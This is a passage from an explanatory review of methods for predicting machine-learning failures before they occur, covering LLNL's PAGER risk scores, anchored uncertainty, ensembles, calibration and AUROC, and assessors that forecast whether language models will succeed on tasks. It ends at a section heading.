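# Predicting AI failures before they happen, and choosing the safeguard to apply

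## What it means to predict a failure instead of detecting it

AI failure prediction means estimating how likely a system is to go wrong on a given input, task or deployment while there is still time to do something else. Failure detection means recognising a failure that has already happened. The idea of predicting failures is older than today's AI models. Engineers who ran large computer systems wanted warning of crashes, and Salfner (2012), in *Proactive Fault Management*, defined their task as using live monitoring data to spot situations that will probably turn into a failure.

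A simulation project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, shows how these parts work together. Its scientists simulate whole devices by stepping through time on a grid. At each step, for each element of the grid, the main program calls smaller programs to work out physics too fine for the grid to resolve, such as chemical reactions. According to LLNL's project description, these calls can quickly take up most of the computing time. One way to reduce that time is to replace the smaller programs with a surrogate, a model that has learned from their earlier runs to give roughly the same answers with much less computation.

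Surrogates do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and they fail silently. The surrogate returns a plausible number, the simulation carries it into the next time step, and the final result is wrong without anyone noticing. LLNL's remedy is to attach a risk score to the surrogate's answers, using a method called PAGER. According to an LLNL article on PAGER, if the score flags a failure, the simulation should run the exact physics code for that time step and then move on. Otherwise, it should keep the surrogate's answer. The article uses the word "detect" for this, but it is prediction in the sense above, because nobody has compared the surrogate's answer with the true one. That comparison would require running the code that the surrogate is there to replace. LLNL wrote only that its scientists were beginning to use PAGER this way, and gave no results.

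This approach has three parts: an estimate of how likely an answer is to be too far off, a rule that picks the response (here, calling the physics code above a certain risk score), and a loop that improves the system over time. *Autonomous Multiscale Simulations* (Bremer, 2023), a set of slides labelled as work in progress, sketches that loop. When confidence in the surrogate is low, the physics code runs and its results join a queue of possible training data. A filter sorts them by similarity, and the surrogate automatically retrains on a selection. Each part can be good while the others are bad. An excellent risk estimate helps little if the fallback is no better than the surrogate, and no rule can make up for an estimate that misses the failures.

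*Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (Abdulah, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results from simulating a jet of vapour that lands on a surface and grows a perovskite crystal, a material of interest for solar cells. Surrogate models predict how much of each of six chemical species lands on the surface, and give a variance with each prediction. If the largest of the six variances exceeds a fixed threshold, the program runs a full atom-by-atom simulation for that spot and retrains the surrogates on the result. Without surrogates, 500 time steps would take 96,000 full simulations. With them, the program needed full simulations at about 1% of grid cells in the first step, and at about 0.1% or none within ten steps. The overall saving was a factor of 100 to 1,000, and with a cautious threshold the errors were typically within 10–20%.

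### How wrong is wrong?

Is an error of 20% a failure? That depends on what the number is for, and somebody has to decide.

In classification, where a model picks a label, it seems easy to define a failure. A luggage scanner fails if it labels a bag with a knife in it as clear. In regression, where a model predicts a quantity, every prediction has some error, and *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that the error people can tolerate depends on the use. So people have to set a tolerance in advance and count any outcome outside it as a failure.

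The perovskite simulation shows why. With the loosest threshold Abdulah and colleagues compared, the surrogates' final figure was off by about 46% for lead iodide and about 984% for iodide ions. The absolute errors were similar, but the percentage for iodide is much larger because the true amount is close to zero. A 50% tolerance on relative error therefore passes lead iodide and fails iodide ions, while a tolerance on absolute error treats them about the same. Either tolerance could be right for some purpose, but anyone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the predictor look good.

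Tasks for language models have the same problem, though it is less obvious. *Blind Spots*, a 2026 study of small models working at a computer's command line, counts an attempt that ends in a technical error as a failure, which is reasonable but not the only option. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that 11 of 92 open conjectures in geometric analysis were solved by one way of counting, and 9 by a stricter one.

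### Four points at which to estimate the risk

The earliest estimate comes before release. The developer knows the model's size, how much computing power and data went into it, and how it did on test tasks, but not yet what users will ask. The estimate therefore covers how often the model will fail overall and under what conditions. Almost every response is still possible at this stage, including training the model further, restricting its uses, adding safeguards, or withholding it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out this area as a research field, uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a predictor expects the system to work. A car that cannot cope with fog is still useful if its owner can tell beforehand which trips will be foggy.

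Before a run, the specific task is known but the system has not started on it, so there may be very little evidence on which to base a prediction. In *Blind Spots* (2026), each model estimated its chance of success from the task instruction alone, without access to the computer it would work on. The paper averaged five such estimates per task. An estimate made this way will not reflect a missing file or a tool that does not run. Predicting at this point is attractive because nothing has gone wrong yet and little money has been spent on the attempt. The operator can decline the task, pass it to a stronger model or a person, or ask for more information.

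As a run proceeds, the evidence about whether it will fail improves, but less time is left to prevent the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the prediction problem formally for a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces short sequences of movements. Every run is labeled 1 for failure or 0 for success, and every failed run also has a failure time and a failure mode (the kind of thing that went wrong). The aim is to predict the failure before that time, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The failure onset is the point when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a person would need to take over. An alarm at or before the onset counts as early, and any later alarm counts as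 detection.

The possible responses depend on how early the alarm comes. If there is time, the robot can pause, try a different movement, switch to a simpler controller or call for help. Predicting the failure mode helps with the choice, since a robot about to drop a cup needs a different correction from one reaching for the wrong cup. A warning may be useful even when the failure is unavoidable. Salfner distinguishes actions that avoid downtime, such as moving work off a machine before it crashes, from actions that shorten it, such as preparing the repair.

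The last chance to predict a failure comes after the system has produced an output but before anyone has acted on it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls predictors that use the output "reactive" and those that run before the system does "anticipative". It notes that deciding is easier once the output is available, especially where safety is concerned. The output may already be wrong, but its use can still be prevented. In *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) apply this to models that help run computer systems. Their framework measures the uncertainty of each prediction, rejects unreliable ones before they do harm, and falls back to a safe strategy. Someone could also check the output by hand or compute it again. However, the resources used to produce the output can't be recovered, and for a robot whose output is a movement, there may be almost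 no time between output and action.

How to classify the Livermore check depends on what counts as a run. If each call to the surrogate is a run, the check comes after the output and before the action, but if the whole simulation is the run, it is a warning during the run. Either description is fine as long as it is clear which outcome counts as the failure.

### What makes a risk score good

A risk score is any number that rises with the expected chance or size of failure. We can want two different things from it, and a score can easily provide one without the other. Suppose a hypothetical system handles 100 cases and fails on 20, and a predictor had assigned each case one of four chances of failure beforehand.

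| Stated chance of failure | Cases | Failures | Successes | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 70% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 30% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

As a ranking, this is perfect. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The 20 failures and 80 successes form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, and the failure has the higher score in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5. If two of the failures in the top row had scored 30% instead, each would rank below 30 successes and tie with the other 50. Ties count half, so the AUROC would be (18 × 80 + 2 × 25) / 1,600, or about 0.93.

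The probabilities in the table are poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 30% of the cases with a stated risk of 30% should fail. In the table, none of them do. The average stated risk is 46%, but the actual failure rate is 20%.

Inaccurate probabilities matter even when the ranking is perfect, because an operator may use them to decide when to raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of would-be successes that do. An operator who takes the probabilities at face value might well want an alarm whenever the risk is 50% or more. That catches all 20 failures but also stops 30 of the 80 cases that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 37.5%. With the alarm at 70%, the detection rate is still 100% and there are no false alarms. With the alarm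 at 90%, half of the failures are missed. Salfner warns that frequent false alarms and missed failures can leave a system available for less of the time than before.

Bad calibration is often the easier fault to fix. Given enough past cases, one can look up how often each score led to failure and report that rate instead, which need not change the ranking much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an example with 554 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model's average confidence was 97%, but it was right 53% of the time. Recalibration removed the overconfidence by lowering average confidence to 53%, but the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.644 to 0.623. The score was still only a little better than guessing at telling right decisions from wrong ones. As an extreme example, a predictor that gives each of the 100 cases in the table a 20% risk is calibrated, but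 its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for deciding which cases to check.

The test on open conjectures is close to the opposite case, because the model's probabilities were far too high but still ranked the conjectures usefully. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the model gave an average chance of success of 61.7% and solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.351. Giving every conjecture a 50% chance would have scored better, at 0.25. The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved about 5% of the conjectures to which it gave a chance in the fifties, and three of the eight to which it gave a chance in the eighties. Someone with the budget to try ten conjectures could use that ranking to choose them, though nine successes are too few to make the exact AUROC reliable. The counting rule also affects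 the result. On the 92 conjectures mentioned earlier, the AUROC is 0.660 with 11 counted as solved and 0.718 with 9.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also criticizes the common practice of pooling every step of every task into one AUROC calculation. The result can be high merely because the steps from successful runs came from easier tasks or were closer to the end of the run. A pooled AUROC is useful for deciding which tasks to avoid, but it is weak evidence that the score can identify an attempt that is going wrong. To test that, the study compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

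### Too little data, and the wrong data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data could reduce it. The variance in the perovskite simulation estimates this uncertainty. It shrinks towards zero as full calculations accumulate near a given set of conditions, so the program needs fewer of them as it goes on. More data can't remove every kind of uncertainty. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, where the best possible forecaster always predicts heads with 70% probability and still has a Brier score of 0.21. Abdulah and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried a variance threshold of 0.01. The surrogate's predictions became unreasonable, and they think this was probably because the threshold was below the natural randomness of the atom-by-atom simulations and the surrogate was fitting noise.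 Low epistemic uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a small error, which is why PAGER uses a second score alongside it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used to train or calibrate it. It can be mild, as when a driving system trained on fog on straight roads and clear weather on winding ones encounters a winding road in fog. Thiagarajan and colleagues call such new combinations of familiar features "out of support", as opposed to "out of distribution" inputs, which come from a different space. The system's own operation can also cause shift. As the simulated crystal grows, it draws material out of the vapour, so the surrogates are used under conditions that their initial training data did not cover. Shift can make the risk score unreliable as well as the predictions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language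 models were underconfident on an easy version of one test, where they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time, and that they drifted towards overconfidence as the questions got harder. A developer who recalibrated on the easy questions alone would raise the stated confidence, which would worsen calibration on the hard ones.

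## Estimating risk from uncertainty and from misfit with the training data

The most common way to get a risk score for a neural network is to train several copies and measure how much they disagree. In a deep ensemble, every copy has the same design and training data but starts from different random weights. The prediction is the average of the copies' answers, and the risk score is their spread. The copies should agree where the training data determine the answer, and can differ more elsewhere. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats deep ensembles as the strongest baseline, though their lead over other methods narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. They also take a lot of computation, because each copy needs a complete training run. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks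 to get uncertainty estimates for simulated crashes of a single car part.

An ensemble requires several copies of a model, and the copies can agree and all be wrong. PAGER computes two scores. The first measures the spread among predictions, as an ensemble does, but uses a single network. The second measures misfit, or how badly a new input fits in with the training data, and is meant to catch confident mistakes.

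### How a model can be confident and wrong

Thiagarajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable. It equals x² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it equals x² − 20, so the curve drops by 20 at 2.25 and jumps back up by 20 at 3.01. In one example, the training data left out the stretch from 2.2 to 2.7. The model's uncertainty there was low, but its predictions were far from the true curve.

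At x = 2.5 the true value is 6.25 − 20 = −13.75. If every copy of a network continued the parabola into the gap, they would all predict 6.25, so the spread would be zero and the error would be 20. Conversely, a model sometimes extrapolates well to inputs on which its uncertainty is high.

The gap in the example is out of support because the training data include nothing from that part of the input space. The PAGER paper distinguishes out-of-support inputs from out-of-distribution inputs and from in-distribution inputs, which could have appeared in the training data. These three regimes are concepts for thinking about errors. PAGER has only the two scores and does not determine which regime an input belongs to.

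The same problem occurs with other functions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested a deep ensemble on a curve that wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks all failed to learn the wiggles in the same way, so the ensemble gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty where it was systematically wrong. It counted the error as noise in the data, although that region had almost none.

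Their other objection is that all members of an ensemble learn from the same data set, so the spread between their predictions reflects the randomness of training but not the effect of drawing a different sample of data. To estimate the full variation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The ordinary ensemble's spread was smaller than the full variation. They advise treating ensemble estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking separately for systematic error.

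### Getting a spread from one network

PAGER gets its spread from a training method called anchoring, which Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2021) introduced in *Δ-UQ* as a way to estimate uncertainty with a single model. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) developed the method into its present form in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, building on an odd finding. They gave several networks identical starting weights, but subtracted a different constant from all the inputs of each one. The shift doesn't change the problem, yet the trained networks made slightly different predictions, and their disagreement was a good indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

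The explanation comes from the theory of very wide networks, in which a quantity called the neural tangent kernel determines how much training on one input changes the prediction for another. For common network types, shifting all the inputs by the same amount changes the kernel, so training after each shift produces a slightly different function.

Anchoring trains one network on all these shifts. Instead of an input x, the network receives a reference point r, drawn at random from the training data, and the difference x − r. If x is 5 and r is 3, the network receives the pair [3, 2]. The next time x is 5, r might be 1, which makes the pair [1, 4]. Training pushes the network to give the same answer for both pairs. Only the first layer has to be larger, to accept the longer input.

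For a new input, the user runs the network with K different reference points and averages the answers:

μ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ F([rₖ, x − rₖ])

Here F is the trained network and rₖ is the k-th reference point. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the same K answers:

σ(x) = √( (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (F([rₖ, x − rₖ]) − μ(x))² )

Suppose four reference points give 10, 11, 9 and 10. The mean is 10 and the spread is about 0.8. If they give 4, 16, 7 and 13, the mean is still 10 but the spread is about 5.5.

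Why should the choice of reference point matter at all, when the pair always contains the full information about x? Huang, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy*, look at a single linear unit in the first layer. If its weight on the reference point is a and its weight on the difference is b, the output is

ar + b(x − r) = bx + (a − b)r

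When a equals b, the reference point cancels out. Otherwise, each reference point gives a slightly different answer. In a full network with many non-linear layers, the reference points' effects can cancel near the training data, where training has forced the answers to agree, without cancelling elsewhere.

According to Thiagarajan and colleagues, 10 to 20 reference points are usually enough. This requires 10 to 20 quick runs of one network, whereas an ensemble would need 10 to 20 networks. Anchoring also did not make predictions worse in the tests of PAGER. When the task was to estimate the rotation angle of images, R² (the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for) was 0.93 with anchoring and 0.92 without it for angles within the training range. For angles outside that range, R² was 0.81 with anchoring and 0.77 without it.

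Huang and colleagues seem to provide the closest thing to an independent test of anchoring, although they also work at Livermore and thank two of the method's inventors. They trained networks to predict the binding energy of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. To match anchoring's 2,789 reference points, they trained an ensemble of 2,789 separate networks, far more than anyone would use in practice. The two methods gave similar spreads close to the training data. Eight nuclei away from the nearest training example, the ensemble's spread was about three times as large as anchoring's, and much farther out it was orders of magnitude larger. For the nuclei they plotted, a band of three anchored standard deviations still covered the true values.

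They conclude that ensembles can only give an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. This seems to be the opposite of the advice from Jiménez and colleagues, but the two studies examined different situations. The networks that missed the wiggles all made the same mistake, whereas the networks extrapolating to distant nuclei made very different ones. It is also debatable whether the ensemble's spread was too large, because the networks with wild predictions reproduced the training data well, so those data gave no reason to exclude them. The study also tested only anchoring's spread, not PAGER's misfit scores or risk groups.

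### Measuring misfit by swapping the roles

An anchored network can also run with the roles reversed. Normally a training point serves as the reference and the new input is the thing to predict. In reverse anchoring, the new input x serves as the reference, and the network has to predict the target of a training point r from the pair [x, r − x]. The training point's true target, y_r, is on file, so anyone can measure the error without knowing the right answer for x. PAGER's first misfit score is the largest such error:

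Score 1(x) = max over r of | y_r − F([x, r − x]) |

For example, suppose three training points have targets 4, 9 and 16, and the network predicts 4.2, 8.7 and 13.0 when it uses x as the reference. The errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and Score 1 is the largest of these, 3.0. In practice, a random batch of about 100 training points is enough. The paper calls this kind of measure manifold non-conformity, where the manifold is the set of input and output combinations that belong to the problem.

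Score 1 gives only indirect evidence, because its formula does not include the network's prediction for x. A high score means that x is a poor reference point for known cases, and the hope is that the network also predicts badly at such inputs. Because the score takes the largest error, one training point with a faulty target could also dominate it for every input in the batch.

Score 1 can also fail far from the training data, where the network may recover every target so badly that the score can't separate moderate-risk inputs from high-risk ones. Score 2 is meant for these cases and measures how far the input would have to move to work as a reference point. A search adjusts the input in small steps until the network recovers the known targets well, and the score is the distance between the original and adjusted inputs. To keep the adjusted input realistic, the search uses an additional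 anchored network trained to reproduce its own inputs. Anyone who reimplements Score 2 has to choose between the paper's formula, which searches separately for each training point and takes the largest distance, and its pseudocode, which runs one search that suits all the training points on average.

### Sorting inputs into four groups

PAGER uses the two scores to assign inputs to risk groups rather than to predict their error. For each score, it labels the lowest quarter of a batch low, the middle half moderate and the highest quarter high. An input's two labels together determine its risk group.

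| Uncertainty (spread) | Low or moderate misfit | High misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | ID | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

The ID group takes its name from "in-distribution", but membership depends on the scores alone.

Suppose that in some batch the cut-offs for the spread are 0.2 and 0.8, and that a Score 1 above 4.0 counts as high. Here are three invented inputs:

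- Input A has a spread of 0.1 and a Score 1 of 1.5. Its uncertainty is low and its misfit isn't high, so it belongs in ID.
- Input B also has a spread of 0.1, but its Score 1 is 6.0. Low uncertainty with high misfit makes it low risk.
- Input C has a spread of 1.1 and a Score 1 of 6.0, so it is high risk.

The spread alone would not have distinguished A from B. But B also shows a weakness in the rule, because high misfit moves an input up by only one group. If the spread is in the lowest quarter, PAGER can't rate the input above "low risk", even if the model is confidently wrong and the misfit is severe. In the example with the sudden drop, Thiagarajan and colleagues report that PAGER flagged the bad stretch as moderate risk, so by their rule the anchored spread there can't have been in the lowest quarter.

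### Tests against two other methods

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PAGER with DEUP and Data-SUITE. In DEUP (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) run a trained model on held-out cases with known answers, record its errors, and train a second model to predict the size of the error from the input. If they also have an estimate of the noise, they subtract it from the predicted error. If the true average at some input is 10, the noise has a variance of 4, and the model predicts 7, the expected squared error is 4 + 3² = 13, of which a better model could remove 9. An ensemble whose members all predict 7 would have zero spread there, but an error predictor could learn from similar past cases that the error is large.

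The PAGER paper describes DEUP as using uncertainty in place of total risk. Lahlou and colleagues, who developed DEUP, describe nearly the opposite, in that they first predict the total error and then derive the uncertainty from it. They developed DEUP because spread-based measures miss systematic error, a motivation very close to PAGER's.

*Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), by contrast, assesses each row of a table without using the predicting model. It compresses the row to a few numbers, reconstructs each feature from them, and puts an interval around the reconstruction. A value outside its interval marks the row as inconsistent with the training data, and a wide interval marks it as uncertain. The method was designed for odd cases inside the training distribution, but many of PAGER's tests applied it to inputs outside that distribution.

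The main tests used nine data sets, with between 2 and 32,000 input features, on subjects such as robot arms, aircraft wing noise and the binding of drugs to proteins. Each data set had a "gaps" version and a "tails" version. In the "gaps" version, the training data left out every case whose target lay between the 30th and 60th percentiles, so the model had to fill in the middle. In the "tails" version, they left out the top 30% of targets, so the model had to extrapolate. These shifts are artificial, but the paper also used one data set with a natural shift, Skillcraft, and reports that PAGER did better than both rivals there too.

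The paper defines its error rates in an unusual way. The false negative rate is the share of inputs in the ID and low-risk groups whose true error is among the largest 20% in the test set. The false positive rate is the share of inputs in the moderate-risk and high-risk groups whose true error is among the smallest 20%. Sorting inputs at random would give about 20% for both rates.

These rates can look better than a detection rate would. If PAGER put 625 of 1,000 test inputs in the two lower groups, and those included 50 of the 200 largest errors, the false-negative rate would be 50/625, or 8%, even though PAGER had missed a quarter of the worst errors. The false-positive rate is similarly lenient, because an alarm for an input with a middling error counts as neither right nor wrong.

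False-negative rates on some of the data sets were as follows, in percent:

| Data set and version | DEUP | Data-SUITE | PAGER with Score 1 | PAGER with Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy (test function), gaps | 9.25 | 19.69 | 10.86 | 10.65 |
| Airfoil noise, gaps | 8.81 | 5.95 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Drug binding, gaps | 16.51 | 29.18 | 9.26 | 10.11 |
| Airfoil noise, tails | 11.28 | 11.02 | 1.94 | 2.48 |
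| Aircraft ailerons, tails | 18.37 | 17.58 | 9.59 | 9.59 |

Thiagarajan and colleagues claim that PAGER cuts both error rates by more than 50% compared with the baselines, but their tables only partly support this. Nine data sets, each in two versions, and two error rates give 36 comparisons. PAGER with Score 1 has a lower error rate than the better of its two rivals in 34 of them, but it cuts the rate by more than half in only 18, and 12 of those are in the tails version. In the other two comparisons, DEUP has fewer false negatives for Levy with gaps, and Data-SUITE has fewer false positives for one of the robot-arm data sets (10.67% against PAGER's 12.04%).

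The groups also overlap a great deal, with many inputs in a safer group having larger errors than inputs in a riskier one. The paper measures this overlap by dividing the 90th-percentile error of one group by the 10th-percentile error of the next riskier group. A ratio below 1 would mean the groups are almost cleanly separated. PAGER's ratios range from 1.65 to 26.44 across the nine data sets, and they are mostly lower than the rival methods' ratios.

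Score 1 is quick to compute. For 1,000 inputs on the one-variable functions, it took 1.55 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 18.2 seconds for DEUP and 29.8 for Data-SUITE. The latter two times seem to include training extra models, which a user would need to do only once. Score 2 took 40.9 seconds because of its searches, but it usually separates the groups better, and it reduced both error rates when the researchers blurred the test images or added artificial frost. Score 1 is more practical when inputs arrive quickly.

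An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports using both scores. On the rotated images, the false-positive rate was 12.54% with the spread alone, 13.08% with misfit alone and 5.05% with both. The false-negative rate was 13.45% with the spread alone, 13.24% with misfit alone and 10.38% with both. Most of the gain on this task came from fewer false alarms, although the paper describes missed failures as the more important kind of mistake.

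Extra labelled data removed most of PAGER's lead over DEUP. When both methods could use additional calibration data on the rotated-image task, DEUP's false-negative rate fell from 14.90% to 4.64%, while PAGER's fell from 3.34% to 2.59%. The case for PAGER is strongest when a model faces new conditions for which nobody has the right answers yet. If recent, labelled errors are plentiful, a direct error predictor like DEUP is a serious alternative.

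### A ranking is not a probability

Because PAGER uses percentile cut-offs, users don't have to define a failure in advance, which Thiagarajan and colleagues present as an advantage. As a result, though, the risk groups have no fixed meaning. PAGER always labels a quarter of each batch as having "high" uncertainty and puts all of those inputs in the moderate-risk or high-risk group, even if the model is accurate on every one.

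The paper calls its percentile ranges "conditional", which seems to mean that it sets the misfit cut-offs separately within each level of uncertainty. In that case the group sizes are fixed in advance, with 18.75% of the batch in ID, 43.75% at low risk, 31.25% at moderate risk and 6.25% at high risk. The published numbers fit this reading. On the one-variable functions, with 200 test inputs each, the moderate-risk and high-risk groups would together hold 37.5% of the inputs, or 75. PAGER's false-positive rates there include 1.33%, 2.67% and 4.00%, which are one, two and three cases out of 75.

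An easy batch of 200 inputs would therefore still produce 75 warnings, which wastes effort. A hard batch is more dangerous, because PAGER would put 125 of its inputs in the two safest groups even if the model was badly wrong on all 200.

A single input has no percentile, which is a problem when predictions have to be judged one at a time. The Livermore simulation, for instance, has to accept or reject the surrogate's prediction before moving to the next time step. To use PAGER this way, someone would first have to score a reference set and keep the cut-offs. To learn what error to expect above a cut-off, they would also need true answers for the reference set. One way to do this is conformal calibration, which sets thresholds from labelled past cases, but its guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. For that reason, the PAGER paper rejects it for inputs far from the training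 data.

LLNL's article also claims that assessing risk before a failure can help a model decide which safety mechanism to use, but the paper's experiments test only the risk ranking and include no safety mechanism. They don't show whether a moderate-risk input should go to a person or a slower exact program, or how many failures either choice would prevent. The article quotes Vivek Narayanaswamy, one of the developers, as saying that PAGER works on any type of data, including text and graphs. The published tests cover only images and tables of numbers. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adapts anchoring to networks that process graphs, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule, but it covers only the spread and not the other half of PAGER.

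### Which score to trust

More recent work on ensembles mostly supports the concern behind PAGER. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about models that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. The spread also involves no direct comparison with the training inputs.

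How well an ensemble's spread warns of errors depends on the type of network. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty was nearly zero on both regression and classification tasks. Their modest advantage came almost entirely from more accurate predictions, since averaging several networks improves accuracy even if the spread between them gives no useful warning. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) found that the spread tracked the true error better for ordinary fully connected networks than for designs that first compress the chemistry into a few hidden variables. The fully connected ensembles were also better at catching catastrophic errors. Developers therefore can't assume that ensembles will give good warnings with one network design because they did with another.

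An input's distance from the training data may not be a reliable guide to how large a model's error will be. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a test on models of turbulence, every method got much worse outside the training region, but for several of them the largest error was not at the point farthest from the data. Most methods' uncertainty grew with distance and so missed this pattern. The deep ensemble followed the pattern better but was overconfident at the border of the training data, which inputs are likely to reach first as conditions begin to drift. These results favor scores that take the task into account, as Score 1 does through the known targets, although the study did not test PAGER.

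None of these scores can detect a failure caused only by a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) tests whether scores that use only the inputs can identify the batches on which an image classifier does badly. When image corruptions such as blur caused the errors, seven common scores, including the disagreement between two models, had AUROCs of 0.998 or 0.999. The study then shuffled the correct labels of the clean images without changing the images. All seven AUROCs fell to exactly 0.5, because identical images produce identical scores whatever their labels are. A check that used the true labels still scored 1.

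PAGER also cannot detect when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Its misfit scores use only the old targets from the training set, so neither they nor the spread would change. PAGER may detect a sensor drifting out of range, because the drift changes the inputs, but when only the outcomes change, fresh outcomes are needed to reveal that the model is now wrong.

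## Predicting from the task alone whether a language model will succeed

DEUP, one of the methods that Thiagarajan and colleagues tested against PAGER, trains a second model on past errors to predict the error on a new input. The same idea works for language models, where the second model estimates whether the language model will get a question right before it starts answering.

Researchers can estimate whether a language model will succeed at a task from a record of earlier results, or from the model's activations after it has read the question. The main dispute is whether activations, which seem more direct, predict success much better than the wording of the question alone.

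### Training on past results

An assessor is a model that learns from past results to predict whether another system will succeed on a given task. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor's training data as a table in which each row holds a task's features, a system's features, and the system's score on that task.

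Suppose a company has run two language models on 5,000 customer questions and marked all the answers. That gives 10,000 rows of data, one for each model's answer to each question. One row might record that question 812 is 60 words long and contains two negations, that Model B answered it, and that the answer was wrong. An ordinary classifier can learn to predict whether an answer was right from the other entries in its row. Given those entries for a new question, it estimates the model's chance of success. The language models should not have trained on the 5,000 questions, or the classifier will learn from better results than the models would get on new ones.

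An assessor makes its prediction before the system answers, unlike a verifier, which checks the answer afterward. The assessor is also separate from the system it evaluates, so an outside auditor could build one without access to the model's weights.

When the system predicts a quantity, the developer also has to choose which measure of error the assessor should learn. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a company that forecasts household energy use with a model and wants to know the squared error of each forecast in advance. In the researchers' tests, it worked well to train the assessor on a logistic error, which levels off as errors grow, and then convert its predictions into squared errors, rather than train it directly on squared errors. They suspect that extreme errors are mostly noise, which no assessor could predict. This approach is riskier when the operator is most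 worried about rare, very large errors.

*Reject Before You Run* (2022) was an early test with language models. It used a small language model to predict whether a much larger one would succeed at data wrangling, which means turning messy text, forms and spreadsheets into a consistent format. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, report that this could screen out almost half of the failures before the larger models ran, which saved a lot of computation. How useful the screen is also depends on its false-alarm rate, because a person may have to do any wrongly rejected item by hand.

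*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance in AI systems. It compares six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is and System B's on how thick the fog is, so a very simple assessor can predict either. The failures of Systems E and F have no simple pattern, and perhaps none at all. The owner of A can keep it off winding roads, but the owner of E has no similar way to avoid failures. Taken literally, the paper's conclusion would favour a car that crashes on every trip, because its failures are completely predictable. Owners need both predictability and performance, so that success is nearly certain on a large share of trips.

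### Profiling a new model with 100 questions

An assessor for one language model goes out of date when the provider retires that model and developers have to switch to a new version. Training an assessor for each new version would require a large set of marked answers from that version.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to reuse the results of older models. They trained a generic assessor, which predicts success for any pair of model and question. This requires some description of the model. The number of parameters or the make-up of the training data might serve, but companies often keep those secret. So they described each model by how it did on a small, fixed set of reference questions:

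P(success) = h(g(m), f(p))

Here f(p) is the embedding of the question p, a list of numbers that represents its text, g(m) is the model's list of right and wrong answers on the reference questions, and h is the trained classifier. With four reference questions, a model that missed only the third would have g(m) = [1, 1, 0, 1]. If older models with similar lists usually failed on questions like p, the assessor predicts that this one will fail too. To profile a new model, a developer runs it on about 100 reference questions and uses the results as g(m). The assessor can then make a prediction for p even if nobody knows the correct answer.

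The data came from HELM-Lite, a public collection of test results that then covered 30 language models, and from running OpenAI's models, up to a preview version of GPT-4, on 22 reasoning datasets. On questions similar to the training questions, the generic assessor did about as well as assessors trained on the new model's results for the full training set. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more sophisticated selection methods tested.

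On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the assessors did much worse and no method was clearly best. Pacchiardi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict, but the embeddings could also be to blame. An embedding is good at capturing what a question is about, but two chemistry questions can differ greatly in difficulty. An assessor that has learned that a model is good at chemistry also has little basis for predicting how the model will do on another subject.

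### Rating what a task demands

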